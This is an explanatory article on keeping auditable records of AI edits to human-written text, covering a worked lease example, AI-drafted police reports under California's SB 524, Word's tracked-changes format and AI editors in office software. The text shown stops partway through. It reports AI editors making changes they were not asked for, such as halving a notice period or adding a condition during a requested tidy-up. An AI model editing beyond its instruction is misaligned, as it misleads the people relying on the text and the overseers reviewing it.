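# Keeping auditable records of what an AI changed in human-authored documents

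## What a record of AI edits contains and why the finished text cannot replace it

A record of AI edits shows what an AI system changed in a document that a person wrote, and is kept so that someone else can check it later. It is part of the document's provenance, the documented history of a text, including who or what produced and changed it. People use such records for attribution, which means assigning a piece of wording to a person or an AI system. The piece can be any span, or continuous stretch of text, from one character to several paragraphs.

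A finished page looks much the same whoever produced it, and writers' disclosures seldom help. Xexéo (2026) observes in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that current disclosures usually state whether a writer used AI, but rarely how, where in the text, or how anyone reviewed the output.

### One sentence from a lease

A person drafting a lease writes, "The tenant may end the lease by giving sixty days notice to the landlord." They ask an AI to tidy the sentence, and it returns, "The tenant may end the lease by giving the landlord thirty days' written notice." The person notices the number and changes "thirty" back to "sixty".

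Between the first and last versions, "the landlord" moves forward, "to" disappears, "days" gains an apostrophe and "written" is added. The number is the same in both. A reader with only those two versions would conclude that somebody had done some light copy-editing, and would not know that the AI had halved the notice period and a person had caught it. "Sixty" looks like untouched original text, although the person retyped it to overrule the AI.

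The added word "written" presents a different problem because it remains in the final text. A phone call might satisfy the first version of the clause but probably not the last. Nobody asked for that change, and in a list of differences it looks about as important as the change to the apostrophe.

The lease is fictional, but researchers have documented the behaviour, at least in models available in early 2026. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three of the smaller commercial models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to correct grammar, made the conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps" and made it conditional by adding that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

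In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the damage over longer jobs. They gave 19 models reversible tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them again, so that a faultless editor would end up with the original document. After 20 steps, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. These tasks are far heavier than tidying a sentence, and newer models have come out since, so a light edit of a lease is unlikely to lose that much. The errors were few, severe and easy to miss, which is more relevant here than the amount lost.

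Part of the explanation is that language models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model that returns a tidied sentence has usually generated the whole sentence again, token by token, so any number in it can come out wrong. When Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic set of file and code tools, all four did somewhat worse, although tools that let a model change only the words it means to change should help.

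Even a careful check of the AI's output may not replace the record, because a small change in meaning can be harder to catch when the surrounding text has also changed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages (such as "exactly 1.5 percent" for "roughly 1.5 percent") and asked four AI models whether the meaning had survived. The models saw each altered sentence once in an otherwise untouched passage and once with everything around it reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in the first condition and 60 of 77 in the second. GLM 5.3 Flash went from none of 74 to 18 of 78. A short checklist of things to look for, including qualifiers and frequency words, cut the wrong approvals to one or none for three of the four models. Human reviewers may do better, but the lease has the same structure, since the AI changed a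 number inside a sentence that it also rearranged. Kaliutau recommends keeping the original span next to the edited sentence where the exact claim matters, which takes very little effort.

Memory is also a poor substitute for a record. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 86 percent lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote it up, and 95 percent lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote it up. The drop in accuracy is smaller than the drop in odds. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

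### What to write down about each change

An AI can insert, delete, reword or move text. In the lease sentence, it inserted "written", deleted "to", changed "sixty" to "thirty" and moved "the landlord". An AI can also propose wording that a person then accepts, in which case the person made the decision to use the AI's words.

Here is a full record of three of the changes, with invented times.

| Fact | AI changes the number | AI adds a condition | Person corrects the number |
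|---|---|---|---|
| Wording before | sixty | (nothing) | thirty |
| Wording after | thirty | written | sixty |
| Position in the new sentence | characters 53–58 | characters 66–72 | characters 53–57 |
| Time | 10:14:07 | 10:14:07 | 10:15:32 |
| Made by | AI system, with model and version | AI system, with model and version | the drafter |
| Instruction | "Tidy this sentence" | "Tidy this sentence" | none |
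| Approved by | nobody; the drafter reversed it | the drafter, by leaving it in | the drafter |

Regulators have asked for most of these facts for years, with human operators in mind. US federal rules on electronic records, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require time-stamped audit trails and specify that changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". Under that rule, "thirty" has to stay in the record after the drafter corrects it. PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicine inspectorates, covers computer systems in medicine manufacturing in its *Annex 11*. A draft revision of that annex calls for a record of the user, the old and new values, the date and time, and the reason for the change.

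The reason for a change is hard to record when an AI made the edit. Software can prompt a person to explain why they changed a value, but nobody can truthfully say why the AI wrote "thirty", and an explanation it composed afterwards would be more generated text. The closest available substitute is the instruction the drafter gave the AI. It is useful mainly because it shows a mismatch between the request and the edit. In this case, the drafter asked for tidying and the AI changed the notice period.

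The record should include the position of each edit, because a lease may mention sixty days in several clauses. It should also include the model's version, because suppliers replace the model behind a product name and an investigator may need to know which one was running.

Approval is probably the weakest entry in the table. The drafter "approved" the word "written" only by not removing it. Some software records a more definite act. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), for example, logs each request for a suggestion, whether the writer accepted or ignored it, the time and the inserted text. But a click on "accept" doesn't prove that anyone read the words.

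*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a working system that records nearly everything on the full list. Authors type requests to an AI agent directly into their document, and Reactant stores each request separately with its exact wording, the state of the document before and after, and the model's name where available. The agent must also declare which character ranges it added, deleted or transformed, and the software checks that applying those declared changes to the old text produces the new text. This check can't show that the agent understood the request or that the result is correct. Xiao also doesn't list a person's approval among the stored facts.

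### Logs, histories, hashes and signatures

An edit log is a time-ordered list of individual changes, each with its author, time and content. A version history is a series of saved states of a document, which software compares to work out the changes. If the drafter's word processor saved the lease only on opening and closing, its version history would contain the first and last versions of the sentence but not the one with "thirty".

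Software can build a version history from a detailed log, as *IRIS* (2026) does with keystroke records, but a version history lacks the information needed to rebuild the log. In Xiao's example, an agent that corrects a misspelt word can leave the same text before and after as an agent that deletes the word and then independently generates a replacement. More frequent saving would have captured "thirty", but not who asked for which change.

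Logs can also be incomplete. Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it, and the history of the introduction contains 62 saved states. Of these, 38 came from recorded requests and one was the starting text. The other 23 held changes made between requests, which the software could only label as external, whether someone typed the text or pasted it from another program.

A record also needs protection from later rewriting. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. Replacing "sixty" with "thirty" anywhere in a forty-page lease, for example, produces a different hash. Anyone who alters the record can also compute a new hash, so the original hash must be kept where they can't reach it. The PIC/S draft suggests printing it on the page that a person signs in ink. A digital signature does a similar job electronically. It is a value made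 with a secret key, and it lets others check who signed the data and whether the data has changed since.

A perfectly preserved record can still be misleading. *Humanly* (2026) presents a writing environment that logs typing, pasting and AI assistance and issues certificates that outsiders can verify. The paper states that a certificate does not establish who wrote the text, because a writer can read AI output on another device and type it in.

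### Four questions about who wrote a text

Someone who asks who wrote a text may want to know who produced the words, who supplied the ideas, who approved the text, or who answers for it. In the lease, the answers differ within one sentence. The AI supplied both the phrase "written notice" and the idea that notice must be in writing. The drafter came up with the sixty-day period and approved the sentence, and the drafter or their employer will have to answer for it if a tenant sues.

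Medical journals already separate producing text from taking responsibility for it. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. A chatbot can't be an author under these rules, however many of the words it produced, because it can't take responsibility for them.

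An edit log is good evidence of which words the AI changed, and of approval if the software records it. Ideas are harder to trace through a log. Accountability comes from contracts, laws and editorial policies, which no log can replace.

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) took 12,660 human reviews of scientific papers and had AI models polish them, expand a few of the reviewer's points into a full review, or write a review from the paper alone. GPT-4o, one of the models that had produced the reviews, then labelled each polished or expanded sentence by whether its point came from the human. Even when the models were only supposed to paraphrase, between 5.5 and 8.8 percent of the sentences made a point with no support in the human's review, as happened with "written" in the lease. The team also trained classifiers to tell human ideas from AI ideas using the review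 sentences and the papers. These scored about 90 percent on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its findings are right. The score fell to about 60 percent when the researchers removed cues of style, so the classifiers had relied heavily on style to identify whose idea it was. Anyone who may later need to show whose idea something was should keep their notes and instructions as well as the edits.

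### What users, courts and overseers need

Users mostly want to see what changed and undo it. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors correcting AI-drafted answers to patients' questions caught errors more easily when the changes were highlighted. Three of Xiao's colleagues used Xiao's system, Reactant, for over four months. One traced a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student to a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to alter a second file. Another would ask an AI why a sentence read as it did, then check the answer against the stored requests. Three colleagues are a small sample and probably well disposed to the system, but these uses are plausible.

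A court wants reliable evidence of who said what, and it may ask for that evidence long after the event. Zindulka and colleagues point out that judges may require lawyers to identify the AI-generated parts of a filing months later, yet participants in their study were already making mistakes after one week. The court also has to consider whether anyone with an interest in the outcome could have altered the record since.

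Overseers such as inspectors and compliance departments have many documents to check and little time for each. The PIC/S draft says that reading every entry in an audit trail may not be effective and that reviewers should focus on the riskiest changes. It requires records that reviewers can search and sort, and does not accept flat, locked files. Someone reviewing leases, for example, might search for every case in which an AI changed a number.

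These needs conflict when someone undoes an edit. The drafter would be happy for "thirty" to disappear, but a court or an inspector may need to know that it was there. Usually, the software lets the user restore the old wording and logs the reversal as a new entry, leaving the earlier one in place.

### Where the evidence can come from

Records made during writing are the most direct evidence of what an AI changed, but they exist only if someone turned on recording beforehand. A file can also contain a signed history in the C2PA format, an open standard for such histories, and the AI's word choices can contain a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can later detect. Without any of these, investigators have to infer what the AI did from the wording, sometimes using a detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether an AI wrote or edited it.

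In the lease, the drafter removed "thirty" a minute or so after it appeared. A log made at the time would contain the word, and so would a signed history that included the log's entries. A watermark or detector could not reveal it, because both depend on the words still in the text.

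## Deciding what to keep, with AI-drafted police reports as the example

The lease's log keeps the word "thirty" only if someone decided beforehand to save every change, not just the finished sentence. Police departments in the United States have faced the same decision since AI products began drafting their incident reports. The consequences are fairly easy to trace because public-records laws let outsiders see what the departments chose, and California's penal code has a retention rule for such reports.

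### How Draft One produces a report

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One. It generates the narrative, the part of a police report that tells what happened, normally in the first person as if the officer had written it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads its audio, software transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft.
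2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words.
3. The program suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can supply them by typing or speaking, and can add other notes.
4. A language model combines the transcript and the notes into a narrative, with bracketed "[INSERT]" markers where information is missing.
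5. The officer moves the draft into an editor, deals with the markers and corrects mistakes.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, then submits it in Axon's records system or copies it into another company's.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that investigated the product in 2025, says the model is a variant of ChatGPT and does not process the video. A draft can therefore mention a gesture only if someone described it in words or the model guessed.

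Departments can switch on checks against careless approval. One inserts absurd sentences in the draft, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words around counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the requirement without correcting anything.

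When EFF published its findings in July 2025, Axon's Draft One saved neither the first draft of a report nor any later version. Departments that used Axon's records system kept the submitted report there. Officers who used another company's system pasted the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser tab. Axon's senior principal product manager for generative AI told a roundtable that not saving drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

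### What the EFF investigation found

In spring 2025, EFF sent records requests to dozens of agencies it believed were using Draft One. It asked for reports, logs, software settings, contracts, training manuals and policies, and it also read Axon's manuals and marketing. It concluded that the only way to find out afterwards which parts of a report the AI had written was to ask the officer.

Many departments could not find the reports that AI had drafted. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list reports made with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. In Frederick, Colorado, an Axon representative first told the police they would have to go through individual users' audit trails. Axon then exported the list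 from its own internal tracking.

EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports and freely attributes motives to Axon, but the facts about storage do not depend on those motives. The product manager stated those facts publicly, and Axon's current guide still describes text in one version of the editor as existing only in the browser tab.

### Would a usage log be enough?

In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon responded to the criticism by saying that Draft One mirrors the way police already write reports, in which departments have long saved only the final, approved version and an officer remains responsible for it. Axon also pointed to its audit logs, which record use of the tool. An Axon manager compared the AI draft to the drafts an officer makes in a word processor, which nobody expects the officer to save.

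The comparison is fair for the officer's own rewriting, since a rule that made people keep every half-finished sentence would produce a lot of material with little information in it. But EFF seems right to object that Draft One involves two parties, while an officer at a word processor is the only author. If a colleague who had only heard the recording wrote the narrative and the officer signed it, a court would probably want to know what the colleague had written.

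Suppose a defence lawyer obtains the log for a 700-word report. It shows that the officer requested a draft at 23:10 and signed the acknowledgement at 23:14. Reading 700 words takes about three minutes, which leaves little time to check them against the recording, so the lawyer could usefully ask whether the officer did. In the current version, the log also includes the incident type the officer entered. It can show that the department's settings blocked a request and that the officer then changed the incident type to get a draft.

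The lawyer still can't tell which sentences the AI wrote. For example, the report might state that the client agreed to a search, while on the recording he says "yeah" several times as the officer talks. Playing the recording reveals the discrepancy, but not whether the officer or the AI introduced it. The officer can blame the software, or insist that the wording was their own and that they remember him agreeing. Running Draft One again wouldn't settle the question, because the model may generate different text and Axon may have updated it in the meantime.

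Axon's own product development involved comparing drafts with finished reports. Its *FAQ* (2025), dated a few weeks before EFF's report, describes a programme in which software compares each draft with the submitted report, removes personal details and summarises the officer's edits. Axon could keep the summaries for up to seven years. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* covers a feature that learns a department's preferred style from pairs of drafts and finished reports, and deletes its copies of the pairs within six hours. Neither programme would give a lawyer the original text, but they show that comparing the two versions was practical and that Axon saw value in it.

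### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as California's Penal Code section 13663. It requires each law enforcement agency to have a policy that any report written wholly or partly by AI must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The statute allows this notice on each page "or within the body of the text", so one prominent statement would apparently be enough, although most accounts describe a notice on every page.

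The officer who prepared the report must sign it, on paper or electronically, to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must also keep an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. At a minimum, the trail must identify the person who used AI to create the report and any video or audio used to create it.

Summaries of the law disagree about drafts. In *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, LCW, a law firm that advises public agencies, recommends keeping all drafts and recording who made edits. The enacted text requires neither. Agencies must keep "the first draft created" for as long as they keep the official report, and the law defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The law also requires two entries in the audit trail, but does not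 require the names of editors.

The confusion probably comes from earlier versions of the bill. As introduced, the bill covered all drafts created before the final report (LegiPlex, 2025, a legislation tracker). By June 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025), another tracker, it covered only the first draft but still required an audit trail that covered people who made changes. A police officers' association told the radio station KVPR that it had lobbied against keeping every version because of the administrative burden and legal liability (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*).

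An 800-word draft takes up only a few kilobytes, while the video the department already keeps may run to a gigabyte or more. The greater burdens are searching, reviewing and handing over the drafts, and dealing with the awkward questions they may raise. These are reasons to choose carefully which drafts to keep, but a defendant would want the drafts precisely because they may raise such questions.

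California also provides that no draft except the official report counts as an officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence in the AI's draft as something the officer asserted. The provision doesn't bar anyone from using the draft to show what the AI produced. The ordinary rules of evidence govern that use.

The law is narrower than its title suggests. Its definition of AI covers systems that draft narratives from camera recordings and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. The law may not cover an officer who types a report and then asks a chatbot to tidy it, as the drafter did with the lease.

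Utah's law, SB 180, requires less than California's. As EFF describes it, a report containing AI-generated text must carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. EFF describes only California's law as requiring the first draft to be kept. A defendant in Utah can therefore learn from the disclaimer that AI was involved, but the disclaimer doesn't give them a draft to compare with the report.

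### One invented report under the California rule

An officer answers a late-night call to a shop. The officer types a short note before requesting an AI draft of the report, and both the officer and a supervisor edit the draft. The department keeps everything that section 13663 requires, along with the recording.

| Signed report | AI's first draft | What happened | What the kept records show |
|---|---|---|---|
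| "The clerk said the man shoved her." | The same | The clerk said he "brushed past"; the AI made it "shoved" | The draft had "shoved" and the recording does not |
| "She had a red mark on her arm." | "[INSERT any injuries]" | The officer added it | Someone added it after the first draft |
| "He threw the bottle onto the counter." | "He put the bottle on the counter." | The supervisor changed the verb | Someone changed the verb after the first draft |
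| "He had one bottle in his coat." | The same | The officer typed "two" and the supervisor restored "one" | No change |

The first draft is worth keeping. Without it, readers couldn't see the change from "put" to "threw", which could affect what the man is charged with.

The records can't prove that the AI introduced the word "shoved", although it looks like a clear AI error. The officer's note also went into the draft and might have contained the word. Axon does not store what officers type or dictate at that stage, although its audit trail indicates whether they supplied anything. The guide encourages officers to treat these notes as an informal memo for their eyes only. If the trail showed that the officer had supplied no notes, the error would almost certainly have come from the transcription or the model.

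Adding the editors' names would narrow the changes about the red mark and the thrown bottle to two people, but wouldn't show who made which change. If there were only one editor, the two texts and a name would be enough to show who wrote most sentences, unless that person had pasted in wording from somewhere else. With two editors, the department needs an edit log, which would also show that the report briefly mentioned two bottles.

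It may also be unclear which draft counts as the first. Officers can ask Draft One for a shorter or longer version, or add details and generate the text again. The statute protects the initial narrative, but the officer may have based the report on the third version. An organisation writing its own rule could avoid this problem by keeping the first AI draft and any later one that someone inserts into a document.

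The California rule would work even less well for the lease. It would preserve the AI's sentence with "thirty" and the final one with "sixty", but not the drafter's original. A reader would see that someone had corrected the number but could not tell whether the AI or the drafter had made the mistake. The word "written" would appear in both surviving versions, with no sign that the AI had added it. When AI edits a person's text, the most important version to keep is the one from just before the AI's edits.

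### What has happened since January 2026

When Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One as it then worked could not comply unless officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon responded with a retention feature, scheduled for December 2025. Axon says the feature stores the AI's original text but none of the edited versions, and that administrators can download the drafts with their details as a plain text file. The audit trail records each download and deletion. The guide also describes a report on Draft One use across an organisation, which partly addresses EFF's complaint that departments couldn't list their users.

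Retention is off by default so that departments can update their policies before they start storing drafts. A California department that left the setting unchanged would therefore not keep any drafts.

Deletion also needs care. One optional setting removes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it. The guide warns departments that keep reports longer than recordings not to use this setting, because the draft would be deleted too early. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative while partly sealing a case deletes the original drafts entirely unless someone has downloaded them first.

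Departments have responded to the law in different ways. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's policy, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, follows the statute closely and requires the notice on every page. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) authorises no generative AI for writing reports. Fresno's police told KVPR before the law took effect that they already had the audit trail and were working with their supplier on storing first drafts. These are statements of policy and intention, so an outsider would have to request drafts to find out whether departments are keeping them.

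An Arizona case involving a different product tested this in court. In late October 2026, a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving after allegedly finding him travelling at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper's report ended with a notice that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) recounts that court commissioner Daniel Fenzel could not tell whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He therefore could not determine probable cause, the basis for holding the man, and released him.

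The decision did not end the prosecution. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that Fenzel said the case could still go forward. It also reports the police department's reply that troopers must check drafts against the footage and that a supervisor must review each report. Those rules may well be good, but the commissioner had nothing in front of him that showed whether anyone had followed them in this case.

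County prosecutors then emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in narratives, and Grigg (2026) obtained the email for *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the office proposed standard wording after the commissioner had raised the issue in two cases, the other being a domestic violence arrest. Clearer wording may satisfy some judges, but it cannot show which sentences the AI wrote. A first draft stored on a server would not have helped at a brief first hearing either. Attaching the draft to the report, or marking the AI's wording in it, would let a judge see what the AI wrote during the hearing itself.

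The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report became news in January 2026. A report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of the recording. A police sergeant confirmed the story to FOX 13 News. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells it and argues that such absurd errors are the safest kind because nobody would believe them. It gives a hypothetical example of a dangerous error, in which a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband is reported as having reached "into" it.

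Known errors are a poor guide to how often AI drafts go wrong. Reviewers notice absurd errors more easily than subtle ones, such as a wrong preposition, and when an officer does correct a subtle error, the evidence disappears unless the department keeps the draft. A department with a few hundred first drafts, final reports and recordings could count how often the AI departed from the recording and how often officers caught it, even without knowing which editor made each change.

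Keeping drafts in bulk could also help with a concern Stanley (2026) raises in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Stanley argues that companies selling report-writing AI may also sell other police equipment, and so have an incentive to care how reports portray it. A slight tendency to omit a product or describe it favorably would be almost impossible to spot in one report, but it might show up across thousands of drafts.

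### Decisions for any organisation

Organisations that let AI draft or edit their documents can take some starting points from the police example. A firm that prepares leases would need more detailed records than one that uses AI for its newsletter.

| Decision | Starting point | Where to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents? | Those that could affect someone's liberty, health, money or job | If the software can't keep a record, write these without AI |
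| Which changes? | The human text before AI editing, the instructions and notes, every AI version that someone used, and the final text | People may write less freely in notes they know will be kept |
| How much detail? | Saved versions for a single editor; a log of each change where several people or AI tools edit | Saved versions miss changes that someone later reverses |
| How long? | At least as long as the final document | Automatic deletion of source material may take the drafts with it |
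| Who may read it? | The writer, reviewers, and anyone with a legal right to challenge the document | Writers should not be able to delete entries, and suppliers should need permission to read them |

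## Capturing each change as it is made

Besides a version history or an edit log, a word processor can keep tracked changes. It stores these insertions and deletions in the document and shows them as proposals until someone accepts or rejects them. Each of the three methods loses different information.

| Method | What it stores | What it loses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes | Each pending insertion and deletion, with a name and a time | Every mark that someone accepts or rejects | Reviewing an AI's edits before they become final |
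| Version history | The whole text at certain moments | Anything that came and went between two saves | Recovering the text from before an AI edit |
| Edit log | Every insertion and deletion, in order | The instruction behind a change, unless the software saves that too | Documents with several editors, or ones that may end up in a dispute |

### What a Word file stores

A .docx file is a zip archive that consists mostly of text files. If Track Changes is on and an AI replaces "sixty" with "thirty", the file for the main text will contain something like this:

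```xml
<w:del w:id="1" w:author="AI editor" w:date="2026-12-01T10:14:00Z">
  <w:r><w:delText>sixty</w:delText></w:r>
</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="2" w:author="AI editor" w:date="2026-12-01T10:14:00Z">
  <w:r><w:t>thirty</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
```

The first block marks a deletion and the second an insertion. When someone accepts the change, Word removes the first block, including "sixty", and turns "thirty" into ordinary text. When someone rejects it, Word removes "thirty" and turns "sixty" back into ordinary text. Word deletes the name and time in both cases, so a lease with no pending changes looks the same whether or not anyone ever tracked changes to it.

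The name and date can be edited. Anyone can unzip the file, replace "AI editor" with a colleague's name and zip it up again, and Word will display the false name without a warning. It is easier to change the name in Word's options, since Microsoft says that whatever the user enters there will appear next to their edits. Names can also be lost by accident. Legal Office Guru's *Why does Track Changes show "Author" for all changes?* describes a security feature that relabels everyone's changes as "Author" when someone saves the file, which would make the drafter and the AI look like one person.

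The name also affects what Word keeps. If the AI's "thirty" carries the AI's name and the drafter deletes it to restore "sixty", Word keeps "thirty" in the file, struck through, because one editor has deleted another's insertion. But if "thirty" carries the drafter's name, Word treats the deletion as a person correcting their own typing and removes the word completely. The file then shows only that the drafter deleted "sixty" and typed "sixty". When an AI editor works under the user's name, the record can therefore lose its most important entry, the AI's insertion, even if tracking was on the whole time.

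### Version histories and edit logs

A Word document's version history is usually stored outside the file. Microsoft's storage services, OneDrive and SharePoint, keep it for documents saved there, so a copy sent by email arrives without it. Google Docs keeps its version history on Google's servers, and a duplicate of a document starts a new history.

Even if the service happened to save a version during the 85 seconds when the lease said "thirty", that version might not last until a dispute over the notice period, which may well begin a year or two after the edit. Google sometimes merges older versions to save space, and SharePoint administrators can limit the number or age of the versions it keeps.

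An edit log records each change as it is made, regardless of when the software saves. Google Docs uses one internally to help several people type in a document at once, and browser extensions can replay it almost keystroke by keystroke.

An edit log records operations, which may be much larger than the changes they produce. If the AI regenerates the whole lease sentence, the log may contain just two entries, a deletion of 73 characters and an insertion of 80. These entries are accurate, but they attribute "The tenant may end the lease" to the AI, even though the drafter wrote it. Someone still has to compare the two sentences to find out what changed.

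### How AI editors behave in 2026

Microsoft and Anthropic both offer AI editing with tracked changes in Word. Neither clearly promises to track every edit, and their user documentation doesn't make clear whose name appears on the edits.

| AI editor | Does it track edits by default? | Whose name is on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word | Microsoft's pages conflict; assume not | Probably the user's |
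| Microsoft's Legal Agent in Word | Yes, once the user clicks "Accept" | Probably the user's |
| Anthropic's Claude for Word | No; the user has to enter a tracked-changes mode | Reportedly "Claude" |
| Gemini in Google Docs | Probably not, unless the user is in Suggesting mode | Probably the user's |

Copilot used to be mainly a chat panel beside the document. Microsoft's *RM557673* (2026), a product roadmap entry from February, describes a new default in which Copilot edits the document directly. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*, the panel now opens with Edit mode on, so if a drafter asks Copilot to tidy a sentence in a lease, it will normally change the lease itself. The exception is shared documents, where Copilot first shows a preview in the chat for the user to approve.

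Microsoft's pages conflict on how Copilot's edits in Word are tracked. In April, *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) announced word-level tracked changes that are "visible by default" and said that users could turn on tracking from Copilot. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *MC1384426* (2026), repeated this in June as the features began their general release. But Microsoft's help page, *Edit with Copilot in Word*, states that Copilot can't turn tracking on or off and tracks its edits only if Track Changes is already on.

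The help page is probably out of date, because it also says that Copilot can't add comments, and Hendrich lists adding comments among the new features. But "visible by default" may not mean "tracked by default", and Hendrich's first example prompt begins by telling Copilot to turn on Track Changes. It is safer to assume that tracking is off until marks appear on the page. The help page also says that a comment may disappear if Copilot changes the paragraph it belongs to, so a colleague's note about the notice period could be lost along with the old wording.

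Microsoft's Legal Agent, a preview tool for reviewing contracts, is more predictable. *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)* explains that the user reviews each suggestion in a side panel, and that clicking "Accept" puts it in the document as a tracked change. Someone then has to accept the change again in Word to make it final. Suggestions that the user dismisses never reach the document, so the file has no record of them.

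In Chris Menard Training's *How to Use the Copilot Legal Agent to Redline Documents in Word*, the agent's comments appeared under the trainer's name. Its tracked edits probably carry that name too, although the trainer doesn't say so. If they do, a user who deletes a word the agent inserted will also remove it from the record.

Excel is ahead of Word here. *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026) describes a Copilot icon in the web version's list of changes that marks edits a collaborator made with Copilot, so the list shows both the person and the tool. According to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*, Excel tracks changes for up to 365 days and users can ask which ones Copilot made, though edits from unsupported versions or untracked features may be missing.

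Word files may now contain other signs of AI use. Microsoft (2026), in documentation updated on 30 November, describes machine-readable information, including watermarks and C2PA credentials, for text that its AI features created or altered. Office Watch's *A Loop feature that should be in all Office apps*, an undated and probably older article, reports finding no marker for Copilot's text inside a Word file. Knowing that AI altered a lease is useful, but a reader would still need the earlier wording to see what it altered.

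Anthropic's add-in, Claude for Word, has a tracked-changes mode that, according to Anthropic, shows the old text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion. Digital Citizen's *What Is Claude for Word and How It Changes Document Work* reports that these edits carry the name "Claude", which is the best arrangement for a record, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't confirm the name. The article also describes every edit as tracked, while Anthropic describes tracking as a mode the user has to enter.

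The instruction to the AI is easier to lose than the edit. Claude for Word keeps its chat history in the browser storage of the user's own computer, and Anthropic normally deletes its copy within 30 days. Some Windows users found their chat history missing after Microsoft 365 updates in September and October 2026. Enterprise customers who have enabled Anthropic's Compliance API can also use it to collect records of their use of Claude for Word. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, neither the API nor the company's audit logs covered the add-in during the test release in April. The audit logs still don't cover it.

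Copilot users can choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, or use automatic selection, so an entry labeled only "Copilot" doesn't identify the model.

Google Docs has a Suggesting mode that works much like tracked changes, but people who can edit a document normally start in Editing mode. Gemini, Google's AI, has usually shown its draft separately and let the user insert it. The version history probably records that insertion as an edit by the user's account. Google changes these features often, so their current behavior is worth checking.

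You can test any of these products in two minutes by typing the lease sentence, asking the AI to change "sixty" to "thirty", and checking whether a mark appears and whose name is on it. You can then delete "thirty" by hand and check whether it is still visible as a deletion.

### Comparing two versions word by word

A comparison, or diff, is a computed list of the differences between two versions of a text. The usual method finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other words come in between. Words in this sequence count as kept, all other words in the old version as deleted, and all other words in the new version as inserted.

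Ignoring punctuation, the drafter's sentence and the AI's sentence both begin "The tenant may end the lease by giving". Each then has six more words. The software can put the drafter's six down the side of a grid and the AI's six along the top, and fill in each cell with the length of the longest shared sequence up to that point:

| | the | landlord | thirty | days | written | notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
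| **sixty** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **days** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **notice** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **to** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **landlord** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Where the two words match, the software enters one more than the number diagonally up and to the left. Where they differ, it copies the larger of the number above and the number to the left. Cells outside the grid count as zero.

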